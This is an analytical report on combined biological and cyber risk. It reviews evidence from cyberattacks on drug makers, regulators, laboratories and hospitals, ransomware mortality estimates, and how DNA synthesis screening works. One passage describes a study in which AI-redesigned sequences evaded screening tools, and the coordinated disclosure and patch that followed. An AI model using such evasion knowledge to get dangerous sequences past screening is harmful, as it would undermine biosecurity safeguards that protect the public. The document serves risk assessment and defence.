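Tia Pope's survey for the IEEE workshop helps explain why later authors still had so few measurements to draw on. By its count, about 90% of the 59 relevant publications were conceptual papers or reviews, so only around six were anything else. Conceptual papers can be correct, but reviews summarise earlier work, and if that work is also conceptual, fifty agreeing publications may draw on only a few original observations. The size of this literature is therefore weak evidence that the risk is large. Other presentations at the same workshop described experiments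 on laboratory robots and screening software, so some researchers have begun to collect data.

### The case for scepticism

A sceptic can accept that a combined attack is possible and still think it a poor basis for policy, because how plausible a scenario sounds does not show how likely it is. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success given success in the earlier ones, the whole sequence has a less than 3% chance of succeeding. Added detail makes a scenario easier to believe, even though each further condition makes it less probable. Scenarios that combine biological and cyber misuse are especially prone to this problem because they have more conditions than scenarios about either one.

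*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical and often reflect worst-case speculation more than demonstrated use. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, which also suggests that elaborate attacks are less likely.

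*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly expects AI's effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Known cases fit that description. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith cites a news broadcast that Islamic State supporters made after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. The presenter was AI-generated, but the broadcast was a familiar kind of propaganda.

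Biological weapons have been hard to use even without an accompanying cyberattack. The background paper for the Washington discussion notes that most attempts by non-state groups failed because acquiring, growing, scaling up and weaponising pathogens is so complex. States still find large biological weapons of limited military use because they are difficult to control. A group capable of both a serious cyber intrusion and serious biological work would probably have simpler ways to cause harm. If the group would otherwise have used a simpler method, the compound risk is only the additional harm the more complicated attack would do.

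An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire terrorism experts to help. One reason it gives is that any major AI-enabled attack could lead to the heavy-handed regulation that companies hope to avoid. By this argument, a developer with few specialists might do more good by testing for conventional attack planning than by building tests for rare combinations of biological and cyber capabilities.

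The sceptics' argument is persuasive for groups that want dependable results soon and don't particularly need to cause harm on a large scale. It applies less well to states, or to anyone seeking harm on a scale that simple methods cannot reach. It also assumes that sophisticated methods will stay expensive and unreliable, which AI could change. Terrorists have consistently preferred cheap and reliable tools, but which tools are cheap and reliable has changed over time. The West Point article itself traces modern terrorism partly to dynamite, a new technology in 1867.

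### What an empty record can show

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, defend the use of scenarios. They describe a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. For example, the largest flood on record is a poor guide to the largest possible flood. In their view, the main weakness of current analysis of advanced AI is that nobody can list the catastrophes that need probabilities. They propose to generate and refine scenarios systematically and combine them with quantitative analysis.

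A record with no catastrophes is weak evidence about the level of risk. The table gives the chance of seeing no catastrophe over different periods if the risk stays the same each year.

| Annual chance of a catastrophe | No event in 2 years | No event in 10 years | No event in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 64% | 11% | less than 1% |

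General AI models have had high levels of both biological and cyber capabilities only since about 2025. The lack of a catastrophe so far is decent evidence against a very high risk, but almost no evidence about lower levels of risk. Two years without a catastrophe are almost as likely with an annual risk of 5%, which would be an emergency, as with one of 0.1%, which might be tolerable. The longer history of failed biological attacks is better evidence about past risk, but it mostly involves people who had no help from such models.

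Scenarios that are each very unlikely can add up to a larger risk. If each of 100 separate scenarios has a 0.01% chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens is about 1%. The sceptic's point about long chains of steps is therefore correct for each scenario but does not settle the total risk. However, analysts can invent any number of scenarios, and many will share the same difficult step or describe the same event with different details. Counting these as separate would exaggerate the risk, which is why Carpenter and colleagues' emphasis on refining scenarios matters. A list of scenarios helps analysts identify what could go wrong, but they cannot derive probabilities from it.

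The disagreement depends largely on whether smaller incidents would come before a catastrophe. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and there would be 50 failed attempts or lesser incidents visible to outsiders for every catastrophe. A visible incident would then occur every two years on average, and the chance of seeing none in five years would be only about 8%. Many years without a visible incident would therefore be much stronger evidence for the sceptics than the absence of a catastrophe is. It would be weaker evidence if laboratories and companies often missed intrusions or kept them quiet, or if the first serious attempt was likely to come from a capable group with no visible earlier failures.

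## What cyberattacks on laboratories, drug makers and hospitals have done

Criminals and intelligence services have broken into the computers of drug companies, laboratories and hospitals many times in the past decade. These attacks have interrupted vaccine production, exposed confidential research to theft and delayed medical care. A large study links ransomware attacks on American hospitals to extra patient deaths. No publicly known intrusion appears to have led to the release or theft of a dangerous biological agent. These cases are therefore better evidence that cyberattacks can weaken the response to disease than that they can cause an outbreak.

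### Merck's vaccine production

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread to tens of thousands of computer systems, including some at the American drug company Merck. SecurityWeek's *Malware Attack Disrupts Merck’s Worldwide Operations* (2017) reported that the attack disrupted the company's manufacturing, research and sales. *Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories* (Crawford, Bobrow and colleagues, 2023) adds that some of Merck's operations, including the production of several drugs and vaccines, stopped for several months.

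Merck's accounts indicate what the attack cost. Merck (2017) told investors that it had borrowed doses of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, from a stockpile that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) keeps for children. The borrowing reduced its third-quarter sales by about $240 million, to $10.3 billion. Merck attributed the borrowing to both the temporary shutdown and higher demand, so the attack accounts for only part of that sum. It later replaced some of the doses, which cut the net reduction for the year to $125 million. Merck separately reported losing about $260 million in sales in certain markets during 2017 because of the attack.

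The effect on patients seems to have been small. Crawford and colleagues report that the CDC stockpile and other manufacturers met the demand for the vaccines that Merck could not supply. As a result, the long interruption caused mostly financial harm. That is reassuring about established vaccines, but in the first months of an epidemic a new vaccine would have no stockpile and perhaps only one or two makers, so an interruption of the same length could do far more damage.

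### Spying on COVID-19 research

In July 2020 American, British and Canadian agencies accused APT29, a Russian hacking group, of targeting organisations that were developing COVID-19 vaccines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2020) judged that the group was "almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services" and very probably wanted to steal information. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, co-published the warning. It said the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine rather than sabotage anyone else's, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. Officials also suggested that the group had not had much success.

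American prosecutors have made similar accusations against China. The Justice Department alleges that Xu Zewei, a contract hacker, and others targeted American universities, immunologists and virologists in early 2020 and reported to Chinese intelligence officers. One alleged break-in at a research university dates from around 19 February, three weeks before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* (2026) reports that he appeared in a Houston court in April 2026 on a nine-count indictment. A court has yet to test the allegations.

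It is hard to say whether any of this made the pandemic worse. If stolen research helped another country produce a vaccine sooner, it might have saved lives there. But the episode is evidence that a cyberattack and an epidemic are more likely to overlap than they would be by chance, because intelligence services took an interest in the response to a new disease almost as soon as it began.

The attack on the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, came closer to harming public health. Intruders broke into the agency's systems in late 2020, while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. EMA found they had reached only one software application and had mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. In January 2021 some of the stolen documents, including confidential emails, appeared online. EMA said the intruders had manipulated some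 of the correspondence "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines".

EMA later said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the intruders had selected messages from different people, combined them and added their own titles. The agency kept working throughout, and its timetable for approving vaccines did not change. EMA named no culprit in these statements. Crawford and colleagues describe the attack as a suspected misinformation campaign.

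The attack did not delay any vaccine, but it may have persuaded some people not to take one. Nobody knows how many, if any, and the effect is very hard to measure because so many other things affected people's trust in vaccines at the time. A cyberattack could weaken the response to an epidemic in this way without disabling any machines.

### The Tardigrade dispute

In November 2021 BIO-ISAC, an industry group that shares information about threats to biological companies, reported finding unusually sophisticated malware, which it named Tardigrade. SecurityWeek reports that investigators had found it at a large biological manufacturing plant that spring and at a second facility in October. BIO-ISAC suspected a state intelligence service. BioBright, a company that contributed to the group's report, thought the malware had been made specifically to target biological manufacturers.

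Other specialists soon disagreed. CPO Magazine quotes Vitali Kremez of the security firm Advanced Intel, who matched part of the software to tools that an ordinary ransomware gang used. SiliconANGLE (2021) also mentions researchers who did not consider the software remarkably new.

The disagreement matters for compound risk because a program built for biological manufacturing would suggest that some skilled hackers had taken a particular interest in biology. If the program was an ordinary criminal tool, the two facilities may have been hit by chance, like thousands of other businesses. BioBright was also not fully independent of the original claim, since its chief medical officer belonged to BIO-ISAC. The report is decent evidence that intruders reached two biological manufacturers, but weak evidence that they designed anything for that purpose. It does not establish that they altered a product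 or harmed anyone.

Crawford and colleagues describe a clearer example of access to laboratory equipment. In 2021, hackers broke into a structural biology laboratory at the University of Oxford and showed that they could operate some of its equipment and disable an alarm. The case proves that outsiders can sometimes control physical laboratory equipment. However, the laboratory was not one of the high-security facilities that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and the intrusion did not test the other protections those facilities have.

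### No public case of a released or stolen agent

Crawford and colleagues searched news reports, government documents and research papers for major cyberattacks relevant to high-containment laboratories, which work with pathogens such as Ebola virus. Besides the attacks on Merck, EMA and Oxford, they describe a spying campaign, discovered in 2014, that stole trade secrets from drug companies and research organisations, mostly in Europe and the Middle East. No dangerous agent escaped or went missing in any of their examples, and the same appears to be true of later public incidents.

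They do not claim their list is complete, and they point out that many attacks never become public. Some outcomes would also be easier to hide than others. An escape that made people ill would be hard to hide, although investigators might not trace it to a computer. A stock check might reveal the theft of a sample. The theft of information could easily go unnoticed, because the owner still has the original.

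I would expect few such cases so far in any event.

Most known intruders wanted money or information, and a group that wanted a pathogen would still have needed people who could handle it. The operators and specialists whom Smith and colleagues interviewed also thought that most of today's automated laboratories could not do serious harm even if an intruder controlled them. The clean record is therefore fairly good evidence that this kind of incident has been rare, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if laboratories became more automated or people with different aims gained the necessary skills.

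### South Africa's national laboratories

In June 2024 a ransomware attack disabled computers across South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service (NHLS), which does the laboratory testing for the country's public hospitals and clinics. ProtectionWeb lists the National Institute for Communicable Diseases, the country's centre for outbreak testing, as part of the NHLS.

Accounts of the damage differ. The Record's *South Africa’s national health lab hit with ransomware attack amid mpox outbreak* reported a few days later that all the laboratories were still receiving and processing samples. They could not send results automatically, so staff telephoned the urgent ones to doctors and printed others. Nine months later, *Cyber hack attack* (Ellis, 2025) reported that Koleka Mlisana, the head of the service, had told Parliament that its laboratories went from 400,000 tests a day to none.

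The two accounts could both be true. Mlisana also said that staff drew up a list of essential tests and did them by hand, so the normal service probably stopped while a much smaller manual one continued. Staff could not use their systems for six weeks, when the laboratories would usually have done about 17 million tests. Sumaiya Cassim, a haematologist whose research Ellis cites, found that the time doctors waited for a result doubled in most cases. Some laboratory workers wrote emergency results on their hands and ran upstairs with them.

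Recovery also took longer than the first announcements implied. South Africa's Department of Health declared later in 2024, in *Deputy Minister Joe Phaahla on NHLS efforts to restore operations after cyber-attack*, that operations were fully restored. But Mlisana told Parliament in March 2025 that the number of tests had only just returned to its earlier level. A service can take longer to recover than its computers, especially when there is a backlog.

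The attack came during an outbreak of mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. By the following Tuesday, South Africa had 16 confirmed cases and three deaths. The Department of Health (2024) had told NHLS laboratories to send suspected samples to the communicable diseases institute, so testing for the outbreak depended on the organisation under attack. Bhekisisa's *Update on mpox outbreak and response efforts* (2024) includes a positive test from 23 June, the day after the attack began, so at least one result was still reported.

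Nobody appears to have shown that the attack caused further mpox infections, which would be very difficult with so few cases. Its effect on South Africa's much larger epidemics of HIV and tuberculosis is probably more important. Controlling both depends heavily on laboratory tests, and Ellis calls the NHLS one of the cornerstones of the fight against them. If delayed tests left more people untreated and infectious, the attack made an epidemic worse. Cassim has called for research into how much patients suffered.

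### Four attacks on health services

Several cyberattacks have disrupted health services on a similar scale. In May 2017 ransomware called WannaCry spread to hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS), which cancelled thousands of appointments. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for hospitals and clinics in London. The Record reports that the attack led to thousands of cancelled operations. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test during the attack was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.

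Cancelled appointments are a poor measure of harm, because only some patients can safely wait. Krebs on Security (2019) quotes a specialist who was convinced that researchers would find deaths from WannaCry if they looked in the right way. The specialist relied on a study of city marathons, which close roads and occupy emergency crews. On marathon days, older patients with heart attacks or cardiac arrest spent 4.4 minutes longer in an ambulance, and more of them died within 30 days. If a few minutes can matter that much, a week without computers could plausibly cause deaths at a hospital too, but this is an argument by analogy and does not measure what WannaCry did.

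A cyberattack on 14 May 2021 disrupted Ireland's health service nationwide. Loretta O'Grady, in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*, describes its effect on a Dublin laboratory that screens newborns for rare diseases. Officials switched off every health computer system and disconnected the national network from the internet to contain the attack. Staff immediately lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and many telephones. Much of the disruption therefore came from the shutdown, though leaving the systems on might well have been worse.

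The 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system, harmed hospitals without directly targeting them. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that among hospitals that received emergency federal funding, income from Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, fell by an average of 66% over six weeks compared with a year earlier. These hospitals had all applied for help, so they were probably hit harder than most hospitals. For most of them, the relief money exceeded their losses.

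The attacks in Ireland and South Africa and on Change Healthcare each disrupted many hospitals and clinics at once because they relied on one system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A country with hundreds of laboratories could still lose most of its testing at once if they all share the same software. In an epidemic, an attack on a shared service is likely to matter much more than an attack on a single hospital.

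### Deaths among patients

*Hacked to Pieces?*, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, provides the most useful estimate of how many patients die because of ransomware. It combines a database of attacks on American hospitals with Medicare insurance records. An earlier draft identifies 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

The study could easily have found no deaths. As the draft explains, health economists have often found that hospitals give treatment that does patients no good, so a week with less treatment might do little harm. The attacks did reduce treatment. The number of patients fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reprints.

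Neprash and colleagues compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with those who had already left. This comparison alone would be misleading, because people with minor problems go home quickly, so the patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than average. To correct for this, they also made the same comparison at hospitals that had not been attacked. There, patients still in hospital on the relevant date died 2.8 percentage points more often than patients whose stays had already ended. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was about 1.2 percentage points wider.

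After adjusting for the patients' age, illnesses and treatment, Neprash and colleagues estimated the extra risk of death at 1.27 percentage points, compared with a typical death rate of about 3.7%. A second comparison, with hospitals that were attacked later, gave 1.40 points. These are relative increases of 34% and 38%, or roughly one extra death for every 75 Medicare patients who were in hospital when an attack began. The table gives the main results as deaths per 1,000 patients, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

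| Patients already in hospital when the attack began | Extra deaths per 1,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked hospitals, compared with similar hospitals | 12.7 | 4 to 21 |
| Attacked hospitals, compared with hospitals attacked later | 14.0 | 5 to 23 |
| Attacked hospitals, compared with similar hospitals, without the two largest attacks | 11.5 | 0 to 23 |
| Other hospitals in the same region | 1.3 | −2 to 4 |
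| Nearest neighbouring hospitals | 0.3 | −9 to 9 |

The evidence that ransomware kills patients is good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The true figure could be a third of the main estimate or well above it. The draft's main estimate was lower, at 0.77 points, and not quite statistically significant. The published version improves on the draft by using more closely matched comparison hospitals, but the change in the estimate suggests that the result depends somewhat on which hospitals the researchers choose.

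The timing of the attacks supports the conclusion that they caused the extra deaths. Neprash and colleagues checked ten characteristics of the hospitals in the week before an attack, including death rates and patient numbers, and none predicted when the attack would come. This makes it less likely that criminals tended to strike when hospitals were already in trouble and deaths might have risen anyway.

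In the draft, McGlave and colleagues found more deaths in hospital but no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may have been so ill that they would otherwise have died a few weeks later. The 30-day estimate may also have been too imprecise to show a real increase. The explanation affects any estimate of the years of life lost, because a death brought forward by two weeks is a much smaller loss than the death of someone who would have recovered.

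The study covers only older people with one kind of insurance, and only attacks that became known. It does not measure what happened to patients whom hospitals turned away. It is still far better evidence than a list of cancelled appointments, and it supports the claim that cyberattacks worsen medical care with a number that other researchers can check.

### What happens at neighbouring hospitals

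McGlave and colleagues found that emergency visits fell sharply at attacked hospitals but hardly changed across the surrounding region, which means that nearby hospitals took almost all the displaced patients. About 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021, but the attacks affected roughly a quarter of regional hospital markets. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024), a study of attacks in California, cites an earlier case in which an attack on four facilities raised emergency visits at nearby hospitals by 15%.

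Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in these neighbouring hospitals. Their estimate for hospitals in the same region is precise enough to make a large increase unlikely, but it does not exclude about four extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The estimate for the nearest neighbours is too uncertain to rule out an effect almost as large as the one at the attacked hospitals.

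Patients who need treatment within minutes may fare much worse. AllMind AI's *‘The Pitt’ shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack*, an automated summary of a news article, describes a study of an attack on one hospital. At nearby hospitals, the odds of surviving a cardiac arrest without serious brain damage were almost 90% lower. This figure is second-hand, and cardiac arrests are rare enough that a study of one attack could easily exaggerate the effect. But it doesn't contradict Neprash and colleagues, because a crowded hospital might look after the patients in its beds as well as usual while being dangerously slow to treat someone who has just arrived.

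When a cyberattack hits one hospital, its neighbours normally limit the damage by taking its patients. During an epidemic, every hospital in the region may be full at the same time. An attack that would ordinarily do little harm beyond one hospital could then kill many more people. This is the main reason to expect an epidemic and a cyberattack together to do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.

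### Attacks during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest to a real test of that idea. Ransomware attacks on hospitals were concentrated in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. In 2020 an attack on Universal Health Services, a large American hospital chain, left staff working on paper without access to patients' histories, X-rays or scans. Another attack disabled chemotherapy equipment at the University of Vermont Medical Center. A nurse there told reporters that the only comparable experience had been working in a burns unit after the Boston Marathon bombing.

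McGlave and colleagues cite documents, obtained by journalists and police, showing that large criminal groups deliberately targeted health care during the pandemic. They also suggest that the strain on staff and the rushed adoption of insecure systems for remote appointments gave attackers more opportunities. Estimates of compound risk that treat cyberattacks and epidemics as independent are therefore likely to be too low.

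Even so, ordinary criminal attacks would hit only a small share of a country's hospitals during a short epidemic. The 163 American hospitals in the draft average fewer than five every two months, although the number was higher by the end of the period covered. A long pandemic would overlap with many more attacks, and an attack on a shared national service could affect far more hospitals in a single day.

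A cyberattack and a COVID-19 surge together would be worse than the sum of their separate effects if an attack raised the death rate by more percentage points during a surge than in normal times. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need death rates for four groups of patients: those in hospital during neither an attack nor a surge, during an attack only, during a surge only, and during both.

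McGlave and colleagues do not report this comparison. They adjusted for the date of each admission, which removes the pandemic's general effect on death rates but does not show whether attacks did more harm during the pandemic. They found that attacks increased deaths, but the effect could have been similar throughout, or small before 2020 and much larger afterwards.

The existing data might also be too limited to give an answer. The main published estimate, 1.27 points, has a standard error of 0.44 points. If half the information came from before the pandemic and half from during it, the difference between the two periods would have a standard error of about 0.88 points. The pandemic would then have to increase the effect of an attack by about 1.7 points, more than the entire average effect, for the difference to be statistically significant, so a study could easily miss a compound effect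 that doubled the deaths from each attack.

The criminals behind these attacks also wanted money, and they did not start the pandemic. Someone who planned both harms might do more damage than people who took advantage of one, so the record could understate the risk from a deliberate combination. But COVID-19 put health services under pressure for two years, and few deliberate outbreaks would last that long or spread that widely. Nearly all of these attacks came before AI models could give intruders much help.

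A project led by Neprash may provide better evidence on hospitals. The US National Institutes of Health has awarded it $2.4 million to study the long-term effects of ransomware attacks on rural hospitals and on those that serve many poorer patients, according to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026). The researchers will also survey doctors about what helped their hospitals keep treating people. The project could usefully analyse attacks during COVID-19 surges separately, though this would probably require data from more attacks than the first study had.

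## Sequence screening as a safeguard that depends on software

Cyberattacks on hospitals and laboratories can weaken the response to an outbreak. Synthesis screening works earlier, by making it harder to obtain the material for a pathogen. Because screening runs largely on software, it is a good test of whether cyber capability could weaken a safeguard against biological misuse. The effect of cyber capability is probably small at present, because many companies screen badly or not at all, and the flaws researchers have studied most are gaps in biological knowledge. Computer security will matter more if screening improves.

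### How screening works

When a company receives an order for synthetic DNA, screening software compares the requested sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks the customer, for example by looking at publications, employers and sanctions lists. If doubts remain, a person reviews the order and may ask the customer for more information, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

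Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking customers costs more because it takes staff time. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by two employees of Sentinel Bio, a funder of screening work, cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18. The AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate as a human reviewer's. An order for gene-length DNA typically costs $70 to $210, so the saving could persuade more small companies to check their customers.

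It would also leave more of the work to software. A human reviewer is one of the few parts of the process that could catch a software failure, but an order that the software wrongly clears may never reach a reviewer.

### Why analysts call it a chokepoint

Synthesis turns a digital sequence into physical material, and most people who need synthetic DNA buy it from a company. An American advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government focus on this step (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). That same year, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer.

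IFP reports a comparison of DNA synthesis with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judges none of them to be as promising as DNA synthesis. An order for DNA may reveal a great deal about the buyer's intentions, while an order for a pipette reveals almost nothing. The market for gene-length DNA is also small enough to regulate, with roughly 200 suppliers, of which a third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

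Even where screening works perfectly, it does not stop people from obtaining pathogens from nature or existing collections. It also covers only part of the world market. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening arrangements that outsiders can identify. The supplier count is probably higher because it includes makers of shorter pieces of DNA. Some of the other suppliers may screen without advertising it, so the true proportion that screen could be considerably higher.

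### Failures of biology and failures of computer security

Screening software that nobody has tampered with can still miss a dangerous order, either because its lists are incomplete or because nobody yet knows what the ordered sequence does. An AI model with strong biological capability might make these recognition failures more common, but cyber capability would make no difference.

Computer security fails when someone gains access to a system without permission and changes, reads or blocks something in it. Screening depends on software, databases and order records, which all need protection against this. A model's cyber capability could weaken the safeguard only through this kind of failure. Customer checks can fail with or without a breach, since a company might rely on records that an intruder has altered or believe a false account of who the buyer is.

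The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse because biosecurity researchers use terms borrowed from computer security, such as "vulnerabilities", "patches" and "red-teaming" (testing a safeguard by trying to defeat it), even when no one has broken into a computer system. Readers may therefore mistake a headline about AI defeating DNA screening for evidence of compound risk when it concerns only biological capability.

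In the best-known example, a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some screening tools missed sequences of concern that AI had redesigned. The makers of the screening tools then issued a patch that greatly improved detection, though gaps remained. In other experiments, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their biological function, so a sequence that gets past the software may not work. This is reassuring about the AI tools in the Microsoft-led study, which according to IFP dated from around 2023, but much less so about the AI of 2026.

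The screening software failed to recognize hazardous sequences, so the study is evidence about the biological half of the problem. However, the patch bears indirectly on compound risk because it restored most of the protection that a cyberattack could remove.

### Telling the right people about a flaw

The standard way to handle such discoveries in computer security is coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The Microsoft-led team did the same, and the makers of screening tools had a patch before the study appeared.

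The approach needs some changes for biology. At the 2026 IEEE workshop on cyberbiosecurity, Tessa Alexanian, Jake Beal and Rassin Lababidi explained that the flaws researchers most often study in screening tools tend to affect several tools. The tools draw on the same public databases, which contain errors, and on the same scientific understanding, which changes. A typical flaw in ordinary software, by contrast, is a mistake in one company's product.

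Shared flaws are a form of common-cause failure, so running an order through two tools may add less protection than it seems to. Shared flaws also make disclosure harder, because a researcher has to tell several competing companies at about the same time, and a leak becomes more likely as more people know. A company that announces its repair early may alert people to a weakness that its competitors still have. However, a repair that one company finds may work for the rest.

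The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, founded in 2024, tries to solve this problem. Its members include DNA suppliers, makers of screening tools, policymakers and scientists, and they maintain a standard definition of sequences of concern. IFP reports that they have categorised more than 1.1 million sequences. Through this work, the consortium already has a list of the people who need to know when someone finds a flaw.

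Alexanian and colleagues say that consortium members have taken part in several coordinated responses, including responses to the Microsoft-led study and to one led by Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements based on normal cybersecurity practice. It is also setting up a permanent working group so that researchers and toolmakers do not have to improvise a response each time.

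Publishing the details of a flaw in DNA screening can be dangerous even after a repair is available. In computer security, such details become much less dangerous once most users have installed the repair, but a screening repair protects only the companies that screen and keep their tools up to date. The data behind a study might also still help someone misuse biology. The Microsoft-led team therefore published its main findings but put the sensitive data under controlled access. Researchers who want the data must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that promotes safeguards in biology.

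Controlled access makes results harder to check, because a scientist must first persuade a reviewer that the request is legitimate. Reviewers may turn away honest researchers, particularly those at little-known institutions, or approve someone they should have refused. The system also creates a store of sensitive information that IBBIS must protect from intruders. But some outsiders can still test the findings, which is impossible when researchers publish nothing.

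Much of the evidence about screening is unpublished. An IFP essay mentions a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, but notes that specialists hotly debated its methods. The essay relies instead on several private studies, which its writers say confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate. They helped with one and have reviewed the evidence from two others. They may well be right, and they have a good reason for withholding the details, but readers have to trust people whose employer funds improvements to screening.

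### Why better screening makes computer security more important

As long as many suppliers do not screen, someone with harmful intentions has little reason to attack the computers of those that do. IFP makes the same argument about AI-designed sequences and concludes that persuading more companies to screen is currently more urgent than making the software harder to fool. The argument applies at least as strongly to cyberattacks.

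The table illustrates how this changes as more suppliers screen. Suppose that a person places one order with a randomly chosen supplier, and that working screening stops 90% of dangerous orders. Suppose also that a cyber capability could halve this figure to 45% everywhere. (The numbers are invented, although 80% coverage and 90% effectiveness resemble the targets that IFP proposes for 2030.)

| Suppliers that screen | Dangerous orders filled, screening intact | Dangerous orders filled, screening weakened | Increase |
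|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 87% | 1.2 times |
| 60% | 46% | 73% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 28% | 64% | 2.3 times |
| 95% | 15% | 57% | 3.9 times |

If a biological capability also tripled the number of people placing such orders, the relative excess risk from the combination would be about 0.4 when 30% of suppliers screen and about 2.6 when 80% do. Wider screening is still worthwhile, because fewer dangerous orders get through at 80% coverage even when someone has weakened the software. But the interaction between the two capabilities makes up a larger share of the remaining danger.

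Assuming that screening becomes half as effective everywhere is severe. Separate companies' screening systems would be unlikely to fail together unless they all relied on the same outside service. AI could also help the makers of screening tools find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

IFP describes a fuller model that Sentinel Bio built with help from a consultant, Rocco Casagrande. It accounts for people who are deterred from ordering, can tell which suppliers screen, or try again after a refusal. In that model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once 50–60% of suppliers screen. Much of the benefit comes from the fear of being caught. An intruder who could read or erase a supplier's records might therefore weaken the safeguard without touching the software that compares sequences.

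The model also depends on customers not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP warns that a public list of suppliers that screen would reveal which ones to avoid. American policy has since called for a public list of approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the Department of Health and Human Services will keep the list because researchers with federal funding need to know where they may buy. A company missing from the list may still screen, but the list will reduce the uncertainty on which deterrence depends.

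### Proposals to make screening mandatory

American companies began screening voluntarily in the 2000s, and the government issued its first guidance in 2010. Voluntary screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that their competitors can skip. In June 2026 an open letter urged Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the letter covers synthetic DNA and RNA as well as "the equipment needed to make them".

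Such wide support is unusual, particularly because it includes manufacturers who want rules for their own industry. The AI companies have less to lose, since DNA suppliers and their customers would pay for screening. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but the AI companies' signatures are weaker evidence of its merits than the manufacturers'.

IFP cites an analysis estimating that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. Most of that return comes from preventing pandemics, so the figure depends heavily on guesses about how likely those pandemics are.

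The White House policy of November 2026 partly addresses the problem by requiring approved suppliers to use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. It takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A laboratory that breaks the rules could lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

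Those penalties have no effect on laboratories without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NTI notes that NIST's role in it depends on available funding.

Three bills in Congress would put screening on a firmer legal basis, but none has become law:

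- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States to screen orders and customers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January 2026, and PolicySoup's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as still in committee.
- H.R. 10197, a House bill to improve the security of DNA synthesis, dates from 31 August 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists it as before the Energy and Commerce Committee.
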